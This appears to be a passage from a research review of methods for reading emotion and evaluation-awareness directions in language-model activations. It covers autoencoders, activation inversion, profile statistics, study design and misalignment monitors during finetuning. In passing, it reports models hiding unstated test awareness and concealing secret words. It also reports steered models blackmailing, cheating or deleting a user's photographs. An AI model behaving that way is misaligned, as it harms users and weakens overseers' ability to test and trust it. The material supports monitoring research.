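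A different approach is to train a second model to put activations into words. A *natural language autoencoder*, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, has two parts. A verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation as $\hat h(z)$. Training minimises the error

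$$\mathcal L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z) \rVert^2.$$

Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of the model under study. They are first trained on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used token descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 does not express. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. They flagged 4% of real coding sessions. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the rate, and steering away from it lowered the rate. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

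The rates are not probabilities that the model believes it is being tested. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, the 50-token rule would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. Evaluations and real use also differ in format, so comparing them raises the same problem Devbunova found with probes. The steering result avoids that problem, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can describe a direction the researchers added.

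Editing a description tests it more directly. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of its completions. This supports the description's claim about the planned rhyme, but not its other claims.

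Many of the verbalizer's other claims are false. For a text on Korean history, for example, it mentioned a chronicle that the text did not. Its claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, because nobody knows the right answer for claims about the model's thinking.

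Good reconstruction does not show that a description is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A description can also leave out a state with almost no effect on reconstruction. If the "blissful" readings in the preference experiment are cosines, the highest, 0.038, accounts for about 0.1% of the activation's squared length. A reconstruction could omit that component entirely and still score well, so a description that doesn't mention desperation is weak evidence that the "desperate" reading is wrong.

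The verbalizer may also be guessing from the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier methods by giving the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacked, and found that verbalizers may fail when the input text doesn't contain the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence that descriptions can contain information that isn't in the text. Three copies of a model had each learned to conceal a different word. Given the same text, the descriptions named each copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions.

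When a direction is computed by subtraction, its description can also leave out what was subtracted. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of activations such as "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the target and rarely the subtracted word. A description of the pain direction could likewise mention pain but not the fear that researchers had subtracted from it.

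### Passages that activate a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, take the reverse route. They train a model to write a passage $x$ that activates a given direction $v$ as strongly as possible. The score is the highest cosine at any token,

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big),$$

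where $h_t(x)$ is the activation of the unmodified target model as it reads the passage. Anyone can check the score by running the passage through that model, with no need for a judge or a reconstructor. Searching existing text for the highest readings, as Hollowell did, can find only what someone has already written.

A test of the method used difference-of-means directions for 334 concepts from AxBench, in Qwen3.6-27B. For each direction, a judge read eight generated passages and picked the concept from ten candidates. The judge was right for 95.8% of the directions, compared with 92.8% when using a natural language autoencoder and 61.4% when using the best matches from 10 million tokens of web text. For directions fitted to 119 behaviours, the autoencoder did slightly better than the method, with 85.7% against 83.7%.

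Choosing among ten candidates doesn't test fine distinctions unless the candidates include similar concepts. The pain direction might well produce passages about worthlessness, and a judge choosing between "pain" and "cooking" would still get the answer right. De Schamphelaere and colleagues accept that a passage can match a direction closely and still suggest the wrong interpretation of that direction.

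The passages also cover only part of what a direction responds to. The generator is rewarded for the strongest match, so it keeps writing similar texts. For a fear direction, it might write only about racing hearts, even if the direction also responds to quieter fear. When a language model described autoencoder features from these passages, its descriptions covered 38% of the real texts that activated the features, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus examples. For 6.5% of the features, none of the 64 passages written for the feature activated it.

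Generated passages are most useful for checking whether a direction's name fits. Given the "desperate" direction, the generator might write about desperate people, or it might write about calm people with no options left. The second result would support Peiris's explanation. Running the generator on $-v$ as well would show what is at the opposite end of the direction from desperation.

### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

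Suppose a "desperate" reading is high during a difficult task. The other measures could support it or contradict it in several ways.

| Result | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model says it is desperate | The state is available to the process that writes the report | Steered or emotional wording, or an inference from the transcript |
| The model denies it | The state is absent or unavailable for report | A trained habit of denying inner states |
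| The model says it is desperate, but the reading is low | The direction misses the state | The model invented the answer |
| A description of the activation mentions desperation | The activation contains the information | The verbalizer guessed from the situation |
| Generated passages concern something else | The direction has the wrong name | The passages show only the direction's extreme |

The last kind of disagreement is the strongest evidence against a reading, because it gives reason to doubt the dimension's name without relying on the model's own reports. A model's denial is much weaker evidence. In Ferrara's experiments, steering a model towards pain made it delete a user's photographs, yet the same model did not report pain.

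Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. A self-report should therefore track the internal reading taken before the question was asked, and do so more closely than the model's reports about the user do. The measures should also agree when the visible text doesn't reveal the state. Berg and Kaiser's experiments, which inject valence only into the cache, produce pairs of conversations with the same words but different internal states. If readings, ratings and descriptions all separated these pairs in the same way, the text could not explain the agreement.

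## How to compare profiles across prompt framings

Developers usually want to know how an ordinary prompt affects a model, such as whether a tight deadline makes it more desperate and whether it changes anything else. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same task under two framings, one neutral and one that adds pressure, and measuring several dimensions under each. The measurements for one framing form its profile. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) contrasts profiles with rankings. A ranking places one AI system above another, while a profile can show that the higher-ranked system is more accurate but worse at estimating its own accuracy.

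### Level, spread and shape

Psychologists have compared profiles since the 1940s. In 1953 Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described three ways in which two profiles can differ. According to Budescu (1980), in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, the distinction goes back to Raymond Cattell in 1949. The *level* of a profile is the average of its readings, and its *spread* is how far the readings lie from that average. For a profile $x$ with $K$ readings,

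$$m_x = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k x_k, \qquad s_x = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (x_k - m_x)^2}.$$

The *shape* is the pattern that remains after subtracting the level and dividing by the spread. If pressure raised every emotion reading by the same amount, only the level would change, but the shape would change if "desperate" overtook "calm".

The profile correlation compares shapes and ignores the other two properties:

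$$r = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - m_x)(y_k - m_y)}{K\, s_x s_y}.$$

The Euclidean distance $D$ responds to all three, as one can see by splitting it up:

$$D^2 = \sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2 = K\Big[(m_x - m_y)^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1 - r)\Big].$$

Two profiles can therefore have a correlation of 1 and still be far apart.

Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, applied 43 measures of profile similarity to five sets of human emotion ratings. Most of the measures fell into stable groups, but the ordinary (Pearson) correlation behaved like a rank correlation in some data sets and not in others, so they recommend using a rank correlation instead. Allik and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, are less concerned about the Pearson correlation, noting that it usually performs nearly as well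 as more elaborate indices.

When comparing emotion profiles, a pattern common to all of them is a bigger problem than the choice of coefficient. Most people rate their positive emotions higher than their negative ones, so any two people's profiles look alike. Carlier and colleagues found that raw correlations were high for every couple at every moment, which made it hard to tell similar couples from dissimilar ones. They therefore subtract each emotion's average before comparing profiles.

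Each direction in a model has its own offset, which needs to be subtracted before profiles are compared. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that one model's profiles before and after tuning correlated at 0.9993, but at −0.12 once each version's average activation was subtracted.

A *standardised reading* removes the offset and also puts the dimensions on a common scale:

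$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ come from a reference set, such as several hundred ordinary prompts read at the same layer and token position. A standardised reading of 2 on "angry" means the raw reading is two standard deviations above the reference mean for that dimension.

Both framings need the same reference set, because subtracting each framing's own average from its readings would make the average shift zero, whatever effect the pressure had. Separate averages are suitable for some other studies. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) read the same 5,000 nouns in four prompt contexts and subtracted each context's average over all the nouns. They were comparing how similar the nouns were to one another, so they wanted to remove whatever a prompt added to every noun. A study of framings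 has to keep what the prompt adds to every task, because that is the effect it measures. Carlier and colleagues, who worked with ratings from many cultures, subtracted the average over all cultures because subtracting each culture's own average would have erased the differences between cultural norms.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model performs the same tasks under a neutral and a pressured framing, and researchers take readings on four emotions.

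| | Calm | Desperate | Happy | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral framing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pressured framing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Raw shift | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Reference mean | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reference standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Standardised, neutral | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Standardised, pressured | −0.5 | +5 | −0.5 | +2 |
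| Standardised shift | −1 | +5 | −1 | +2 |

Raw readings can hide differences in how strongly pressure affects each emotion. The four raw shifts are equal in size, but readings on "desperate" hardly vary in ordinary use, so a change of 0.10 is five standard deviations for "desperate" and only one for "calm". "Desperate" accounts for a quarter of the squared distance between the raw profiles and for 81% (25 out of 31) after standardising.

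Standardising the readings changes the profile correlation even more, from 0.12 to −0.88. A rank correlation changes similarly, from 0.21 to −0.94, so whether to standardise matters far more here than which coefficient is used.

Neither correlation is very reliable. The neutral profile is close to the reference means, so its standardised readings are nearly flat and small errors can reverse its shape. If the neutral reading on "desperate" had been 0.12 instead of 0.10, the standardised correlation would have been +0.47. Neutral profiles will often be close to the reference means, because a neutral framing should resemble ordinary use. The shifts between framings are more informative than a correlation between the profiles, and less sensitive to small errors.

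Standardising divides by an estimated standard deviation, so an error in the estimate changes the result. If the reference standard deviation for "desperate" were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the shift would be 2.5 instead of 5. The reference set should therefore be large and resemble the prompts under study. A shift of five standard deviations means only that the reading is unusual for this model, not that the model is five times as desperate as it is un-calm.

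The pressured framing differs from the neutral one in more than pressure, since it may also be longer, more vivid or odder. To measure the effects of these differences, researchers can add a *content-free framing*, a paragraph that matches the pressured one in length, format and vividness but has no deadline, threat or stakes. Keeman's vivid but unemotional texts are a precedent. Suppose the content-free framing shifts the standardised readings by (0, +4, 0, +1) relative to the neutral one.

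| | Calm | Desperate | Happy | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift under pressure | −1 | +5 | −1 | +2 |
| Shift under the content-free framing | 0 | +4 | 0 | +1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Four-fifths of the apparent desperation came from adding a paragraph, regardless of its content. Without that effect, the two pleasant emotions are each one standard deviation lower and the two unpleasant ones are each one standard deviation higher. This looks like a moderate change in valence that isn't specific to desperation.

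The neutral framing cancels out of this calculation. With $P$, $N$ and $C$ for the average readings under the three framings,

$$(P - N) - (C - N) = P - C.$$

The correction amounts to comparing pressure directly with the content-free framing. Those two profiles correlate at 0.95, whereas the pressure and neutral profiles correlate at −0.88. A claim that pressure "reverses the model's emotional profile" would have depended entirely on the baseline.

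However, the subtraction may remove too much. A long paragraph of pointless instructions might itself strain the model, in which case part of the +4 is real. Researchers can write several content-free framings on different subjects. A shift that appears under all of them more likely comes from length or format than from anything they describe.

A complementary control, based on Noël's meaningless directions, keeps the same prompts but changes the direction. If pressure also shifts the activations by four standard deviations along a direction for "tall" or "metallic", the pressured prompts have displaced the activations in general.

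### Why 171 readings are not 171 facts

Four emotions are easy to inspect, but results for all 171 emotion vectors are harder to interpret because many of the vectors are nearly the same. In Gemma 2 27B, "frightened" has a cosine of 0.983 with "afraid", and "scared" is slightly closer to "afraid" than that, so the three readings are close to one measurement taken three times. If a study reported that 120 of the emotions shifted under pressure, that would be weaker evidence than 120 independent shifts.

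The *participation ratio* expresses how much a set of vectors overlaps. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance among the vectors along their $j$-th principal component, it is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The result is 1 if a single component carries all the variance, and $k$ if $k$ components share it equally. For the 171 emotion vectors, Hollowell obtained values between 6.9 and 8.4 in six Gemma 2 models. A second method, which estimates the number of dimensions from each vector's distance to its two nearest neighbours, gave about 4.3. If all the vectors were equally long, a typical cosine of only about 0.35 between pairs, positive or negative, would be enough to reduce 171 vectors to about eight effective dimensions.

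These figures describe only the vectors, but the number of separate facts in a set of readings also depends on how the activations vary. Researchers should compute that number from the readings on their own reference texts. It is probably well below 171. Because the vectors add up to zero, the readings weighted by vector length do too, so anyone who knows 170 of the readings can calculate the last.

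A single change in valence would move nearly all 171 readings, each in proportion to how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, so counting emotions exaggerates the evidence. The usual margin of error for a profile correlation is also wrong, because the formula treats every emotion as an independent observation. For a correlation near zero, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.08 for 171 independent readings and 0.45 for eight.

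The word list also affects how much each kind of emotion counts toward the distance between profiles. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, the family for fear and overwhelm had 29 members and the one for weary lethargy had four. If every word in the fear family shifts by one standard deviation, the squared distance grows by 29, but the same shift in the lethargy family adds only four. Fear counts about seven times as much because English has more words for it, or because the people who compiled the list thought of more, and not because of anything in the model.

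One remedy is a distance that takes the correlations into account. Budescu notes that the Euclidean distance assumes uncorrelated scales, and that John Overall proposed the *Mahalanobis distance* for correlated ones in 1964. With $S$ for the covariance matrix of the readings,

$$D_M = \sqrt{(x - y)^\top S^{-1} (x - y)}.$$

The corrected shift from the example, (−1, +1, −1, +1), has a squared Euclidean distance of 4. If the correlation is 0.6 between two pleasant or two unpleasant emotions and −0.6 between a pleasant and an unpleasant one, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/2.8, or 1.43, because the four emotions usually move together in this way. If "desperate" alone had risen by one standard deviation, the squared Euclidean distance would have been only 1, but the squared Mahalanobis distance would have been 1.96.

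The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is, given how the readings normally vary together. This makes it useful for a monitor that looks for strange states, but it is not well suited to testing whether pressure made things worse for the model. That question concerns ordinary changes in valence, which the formula downweights.

Mahalanobis distance is also unreliable when the readings include near-synonyms. If two readings correlate at 0.987 and move one standard deviation in opposite directions, they add 2/(1 − 0.987), or about 154, to the squared distance, so small measurement errors on "afraid" and "scared" could outweigh the differences in all the other readings. With all 171 emotions, $S^{-1}$ does not exist, because one reading is always a linear combination of the others. Researchers can instead compare the profiles' scores on the first few principal components of the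 readings, or their average readings within each emotion family. Both methods lose fine distinctions between emotions, so a study of "desperate" should keep that reading separate and specify it in advance.

### Whether equal readings mean the same thing

Every comparison so far assumes that a reading of 0.20 on "desperate" stands for the same state under both framings. Psychologists call this property *measurement invariance*, and they test it before comparing groups of people. A standard model for an item $x$ in group $g$ is

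$$x = a_g + b_g\,\theta + e,$$

where $\theta$ is the attribute itself, such as anxiety, and $e$ is random error. The slope $b_g$ is how strongly the item responds to the attribute, and the intercept $a_g$ is the score when $\theta$ is zero.

*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) distinguishes three levels of invariance. *Configural invariance* requires the same items to reflect the same attributes in every group. *Metric invariance* also requires equal slopes. *Scalar invariance*, which is required for comparing average scores between groups, adds equal intercepts. The study's questionnaire had equal slopes across countries but not fully equal intercepts.

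The same model applies to activations. Suppose that under framing $g$ the activation is $h = c_g + \theta\, d_g$ plus noise, where $c_g$ is what the framing adds to every activation and $d_g$ is the direction along which the state appears. A reading on a fixed direction $v$ of length 1 is then

$$h \cdot v = c_g \cdot v + \theta\,(d_g \cdot v) + \text{noise}.$$

The intercept is $c_g \cdot v$ and the slope is $d_g \cdot v$. If the two framings have equal slopes $b$, the shift from neutral to pressured is

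$$(a_P - a_N) + b\,(\theta_P - \theta_N).$$

Only the second term is a change in the state. Both terms move a reading in the same way, so researchers cannot separate them from a single reading, no matter how many tasks they run.

To separate them, psychologists use several items for each attribute. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) describes a common approach for when full invariance fails. The researcher puts both groups on a common scale by holding the slopes and intercepts of a few *anchor items* equal across groups, and lets the other items' slopes and intercepts differ.

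For a state in a language model, the items could be three directions for "desperate", computed separately from stories, dialogues and another writer's texts. If pressure raises the reading on one by three standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, at least one direction has a different intercept or slope under pressure. Agreement between the directions is weaker evidence that their intercepts and slopes have stayed the same, because a framing full of emotional words could shift all the readings alike.

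Slopes are easier to check than intercepts. Researchers can check them by placing known contrasts, such as Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol prompts, after each framing. Suppose the dangerous dose raises "terrified" by 0.06 under the neutral framing and by 0.03 under pressure. The scale may have shrunk by half, or the deadline may have weakened the model's response to the danger. If unrelated contrasts also shrink by half, a change of scale becomes more likely.

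This check cannot measure intercepts, because a constant offset cancels out of any contrast. To measure those, researchers need a case where they are willing to assume that the state is the same under both framings, such as the content-free framing. Subtracting the content-free readings assumes that an extra paragraph moves the zero point without changing the state, and that pressure moves the zero point by the same amount. The readings cannot confirm either assumption, so both need support from behavioural evidence.

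### Fixed vectors or new ones

If a state's direction might differ between framings, researchers may prefer to extract it separately under each. For "desperate", they would place the same desperate and calm stories after the neutral framing and compute the difference of means, then do the same after the pressured framing. Comparing the two vectors tests whether the direction changes with the framing, while comparing readings on one fixed vector measures how much activation along that direction changes.

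A third method skips the emotional texts and subtracts one framing's average activation from another's. *Under Pressure* (2026) did this with a Qwen 3.5 model. For each emotional framing $c$ and each layer, it computed

$$v_c = \bar h_c - \bar h_{\text{calm}}$$

from the last token of the model's responses, and used the length of $v_c$ as a measure of how far the framing separates from the calm one. The paper describes the results as directions that depend on the prompt and not as proof of separate emotional variables.

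The table compares the three methods in simplified cases where the framing does only one thing.

| Effect of the framing | Reading on a fixed vector | Vectors extracted anew under each framing | Difference between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to every activation | Shifts if the addition lies partly along the fixed vector | No change, because the subtraction cancels it | Shows the added vector |
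| Turns the state's direction by 60° | Falls by half although the state is equally strong | Cosine of 0.5 between the two vectors | Shows a change if the state is present |
| Adds something perpendicular to every emotion vector | No change | No change | Shows the added vector |

Fixed vectors keep the scale the same, so they are the natural choice for testing whether a state became stronger. However, if the state's direction has turned, the state can look weaker than it is. New vectors reveal the turn but cannot show a general shift, because each has its own zero point. If pressure made a model much more desperate on every text, the new vectors would look the same as before. The difference between framings misses the least, but it includes every effect of the wording and is not tied to a named state.

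It also needs careful controls. The length of a difference can never be negative, so two framings with identical effects will still seem to separate. With $n$ responses per framing and a total variance of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ among the responses, noise alone produces a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}}.$$

Shuffling the framing labels and repeating the calculation shows how large this is in practice.

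Subtracting the same baseline from every framing can make the differences look more similar than they are. The vectors $\bar h_1 - \bar h_{\text{calm}}$ and $\bar h_2 - \bar h_{\text{calm}}$ contain the same sampling error from the calm responses. Even if the framings had no effect, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.5 when each framing had the same number of responses. A researcher might mistake this for a representation common to fear and anger. Using a separate set of calm responses for each difference removes the problem.

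It is safest to take the main readings with fixed vectors and use new ones to check them. If the cosine between the two versions of "desperate" is close to their split-half ceiling, a change in the vector's direction cannot explain the result. If the cosine is lower, researchers can take readings with both versions on held-out texts under both framings and see whether the conclusion depends on the version used.

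### Designing the comparison

The task text should be identical under every framing, down to spaces and line breaks. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) built 653 groups of matched prompts, each in six versions, such as a formal record or a question of institutional responsibility. They rewrote the prompts for each framing while keeping the intent. This produces more natural prompts than putting a framing paragraph before a fixed text, but it also changes the description of the user's problem, which could itself cause a difference in readings.

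The framing, such as a deadline, should come before the task, because text placed after the task cannot affect the activations on the task's words. The readings should come from the same token under every framing, such as the last token of the task or the colon before the answer. An average over the whole prompt would include the words of the framing, and "hurry" may well raise a reading on "desperate" without changing how the model approaches the task. Readings from the response have a similar problem, because the model writes different words under different framings. Bedoui and colleagues used the last token of the response, as did *Under Pressure*.

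When every framing uses the same tasks, the items are paired. Each task is compared with itself across framings, so it does not matter that a tax question reads as less happy than a birthday poem.

Each framing also needs several wordings. Noël's results on evaluation awareness showed how strongly a direction depends on one paragraph, and the same caution applies to readings. He connects the problem to Herbert Clark's 1973 criticism that psychologists tested a handful of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Similarly, a study that uses only one paragraph to represent pressure supports conclusions about that paragraph, not about pressure in general.

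A *mixed model* accounts for both sources of variation. It treats the tasks and wordings as random samples from larger collections, and the framing as the fixed effect of interest. For task $i$, wording $w$ and framing $f$, with $P_f = 1$ under pressure and 0 otherwise,

$$z_{ifw} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_f + u_i + s_i P_f + q_{fw} + e_{ifw}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of pressure, $u_i$ is the usual reading for the task, $s_i$ is how much more or less than average the task responds to pressure, and $q_{fw}$ is the effect of the particular wording. With $n$ tasks and $k$ wordings per framing, the estimate of $\beta_1$ has a variance of

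$$\frac{2\sigma_q^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{kn}.$$

Pairing cancels the term $u_i$. As with Noël's scores, only more wordings can reduce the first term. In another invented example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for both wordings and responses to pressure, and 1 for the remaining noise. Both designs in the table use 400 prompts per framing.

| Design | Standard error of the effect | A shift of +1 in standard errors |
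|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 400 tasks | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 8 wordings, 50 tasks | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 1 wording, 400 tasks, wording left out of the analysis | 0.075 | 13.3 |

The bottom row shows what a researcher would report if they treated the one wording as the only possible one. Both rows use the same data, but the bottom row looks more certain because it leaves out the largest source of error. A researcher who tests only one wording per framing cannot estimate that error. Noël advises reporting the result for every wording, not just a summary, so that readers can see whether one paragraph is responsible for the average.

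Researchers can also reduce the wording error by writing the framings in pairs. "You have three minutes left" and "You have three hours left" differ by one word, so comparing their readings cancels most of the effect of the wording. A series of deadlines would be better still. If a direction follows the strength of pressure, its reading should rise step by step as the deadline gets closer. An equally large shift for distant and imminent deadlines would suggest that the direction responds only to the topic. Keeman's test set similarly includes lower-stakes versions of some vignettes, such as irritation over a working day in place of a betrayal that ends a relationship. Crossing pressure with format, as Devbunova crossed evaluation with format, would show whether the effect is the same in a chat message and an exam question.

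Testing many dimensions requires a correction. If pressure had no effect, 171 tests at the usual 5% level would still produce between eight and nine significant results on average. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/171, or about 0.0003, the next smallest with 0.05/170, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It is valid for overlapping dimensions but stricter than necessary, because it treats "afraid" and "scared" as two separate chances of a false result.

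A permutation test makes use of the overlap. The researcher shuffles the labels "neutral" and "pressured" among the wordings, recalculates all 171 shifts in units of their standard errors, and records the largest. An observed shift counts as significant if it exceeds this largest shift in at least 95% of the shuffles. The number of wordings limits the test. Eight wordings per framing can be split into two groups in 12,870 ways, but three per framing allow only 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and no shift could count as significant, however large.

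A statistically significant shift can still be too small to matter. Before collecting his data, Hollowell set a minimum difference for most of his comparisons between models. He counted one difference as a null result because it was only a third of the minimum, even though its p-value was below one in a billion. For comparisons between framings, the shift that a content-free framing produces suggests a sensible minimum.

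Choosing the analysis after seeing the results can also bias a comparison. If the errors in 30 layers were independent, the best layer would look about two standard errors better than it is. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge a similar bias in their directions, because they chose each layer by how well it separated a set of texts and then measured the separation on the same texts. Even when the rule for choosing a layer is fixed in advance, the result can depend on a detail such as rounding. Hollowell's rule was to read at two-thirds of the model's depth, which gave layer 17.33 for the smallest Gemma 2 model. He rounded this to 17, but had also planned in advance to check layer 18. The correlation with arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, so almost all of the difference between the smallest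 and largest pretrained models depended on the rounding.

Researchers should therefore use one part of the data to choose the layer, the dimensions and the minimum size, then test the chosen comparison once on the rest. The test data needs new wordings as well as new tasks, because a quirk in one framing paragraph will reappear on every task that follows it. Bedoui and colleagues took a similar approach with classifiers that predicted how far a response read hidden meanings into a user's message. They kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of each split, and in a separate test they trained on five framings and evaluated on the sixth. Balanced accuracy on the unseen framing ranged from about 0.72 to 0.83 depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They also trained a classifier on the words of the prompts alone. It performed strongly, which suggests that vocabulary accounts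 for a substantial part of what the activations predicted.

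## What comparisons of profiles have found

Few published studies compare profiles under two framings of the same task. Most compare a model before and after training, or at different points in a conversation. In all of these studies, a change in a reading could come from a change in the state or in the scale.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same prompts before and after *post-training*, the later training stages that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. Some prompts were neutral questions and others were psychologically challenging, such as asking how the model feels about the possibility that Anthropic will stop offering it. The researchers used the same 171 emotion vectors for both versions and took readings at the colon before the Assistant's answer.

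The profiles before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. Post-training shifted the emotions in much the same way on both sets of prompts (the shifts correlated at 0.90), though the shifts were somewhat larger on the challenging set. The table gives average readings over all prompts for some of the emotions, each rounded separately.

| Emotion | Before | After | Shift |
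|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | +0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | +0.026 | +0.030 |
| Serene | +0.019 | +0.041 | +0.022 |
| Calm | +0.007 | +0.011 | +0.004 |
| Desperate | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Exuberant | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training moved the Assistant towards lower valence and lower arousal. The evidence is stronger for arousal than for valence. "Gloomy" and "sad" rose, but so did the positive emotions "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful", while the negative emotions "spiteful" and "vindictive" fell. "Desperate" and "calm", which had clear effects on blackmail and cheating, barely changed. The published averages don't include each emotion's usual spread, so "brooding" may top the list only because its readings generally vary more.

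The replies changed too. When a user called the model "basically perfect", the pretrained version wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained version wrote that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. This is some independent evidence that the readings reflect the tone of the coming reply, although the researchers chose this example from the prompts with large shifts.

The high correlation between the two sets of shifts could arise simply because post-training adds the same vector $c$ to every activation at the colon. In that case, if the activations keep their length, the reading on emotion $e$ shifts in proportion to $c \cdot v_e$ on every prompt, so the two sets of shifts correlate perfectly. The vector $c$ could represent a more restrained Assistant. It could also come from a change with no emotional meaning, such as the model learning that this colon always opens its own turn,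 if that change lies partly along the emotion vectors.

A control would repeat the comparison in texts where no Assistant is about to speak, such as news articles or plays. In the preference experiment with 64 activities, "blissful" readings on the words describing the activities, which belong to the user's turn, were lower after post-training for nearly every activity, typically by about 0.006. At the colon, they fell by 0.009. The two figures come from different layers, but they suggest that part of the shift is not specific to the start of a reply. Subtracting the shift on neutral prompts from the shift on challenging ones would remove any shift common to both and show how post-training changed the model's response to difficulty.

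### Whether the emotion vectors kept their meaning

Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the emotion vectors kept their meaning through post-training. They did not measure whether the directions themselves changed, but they supported the assumption with a steering test, repeating the preference experiment on the pretrained model with the same vectors. The correlation between a vector's readings and the model's preferences again predicted the effect of steering with that vector, at 0.87 compared with 0.85 in the post-trained model.

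This is good evidence that the vectors already affected choices before post-training, and in the same direction. It is weaker evidence for the comparison of averages. As in the original experiment, valence alone could produce most of the correlation, so the test hardly distinguishes "brooding" from "gloomy". It also doesn't test the zero point, because steering measures the effect of adding a vector, not the reading an unchanged state would give. Extracting a second set of vectors from the pretrained model, using the same stories, would show how much post-training had changed each direction.

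The shifts grow from early to mid-late layers, and there are two possible explanations for this as well. Sofroniew and colleagues think that later layers carry the emotional tone of the planned reply, which post-training would change most. But every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the effects of weight changes also accumulate, and later activations would probably differ more even on a dimension unrelated to emotion, such as "metallic".

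Fixed vectors can also miss a large change in behavior. Before post-training, being free from human oversight had an Elo score of 1,619, among the moderately attractive activities. Afterwards it scored 620, close to the bottom. The researchers calculated the two scores slightly differently, but the fall in rank is clear. The "blissful" reading for this activity fell by only about 0.006, a drop similar to that for harmless activities, and the "hostile" reading hardly changed.

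### Finetuning that changes a model's character

Developers and users often train a finished model further on a narrow task. This can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on, say, bad medical advice also starts to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Chen and colleagues used their persona vectors to monitor and predict such changes in character. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a profile of several traits works better than a single vector.

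They extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten steps of finetuning, they ran the same 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each original direction. They then fitted a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven shifts, and tested it on three datasets not used for fitting. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

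| Input to the monitor | Type of regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-trait profile | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven-trait profile | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of the seven-trait shifts | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the whole shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

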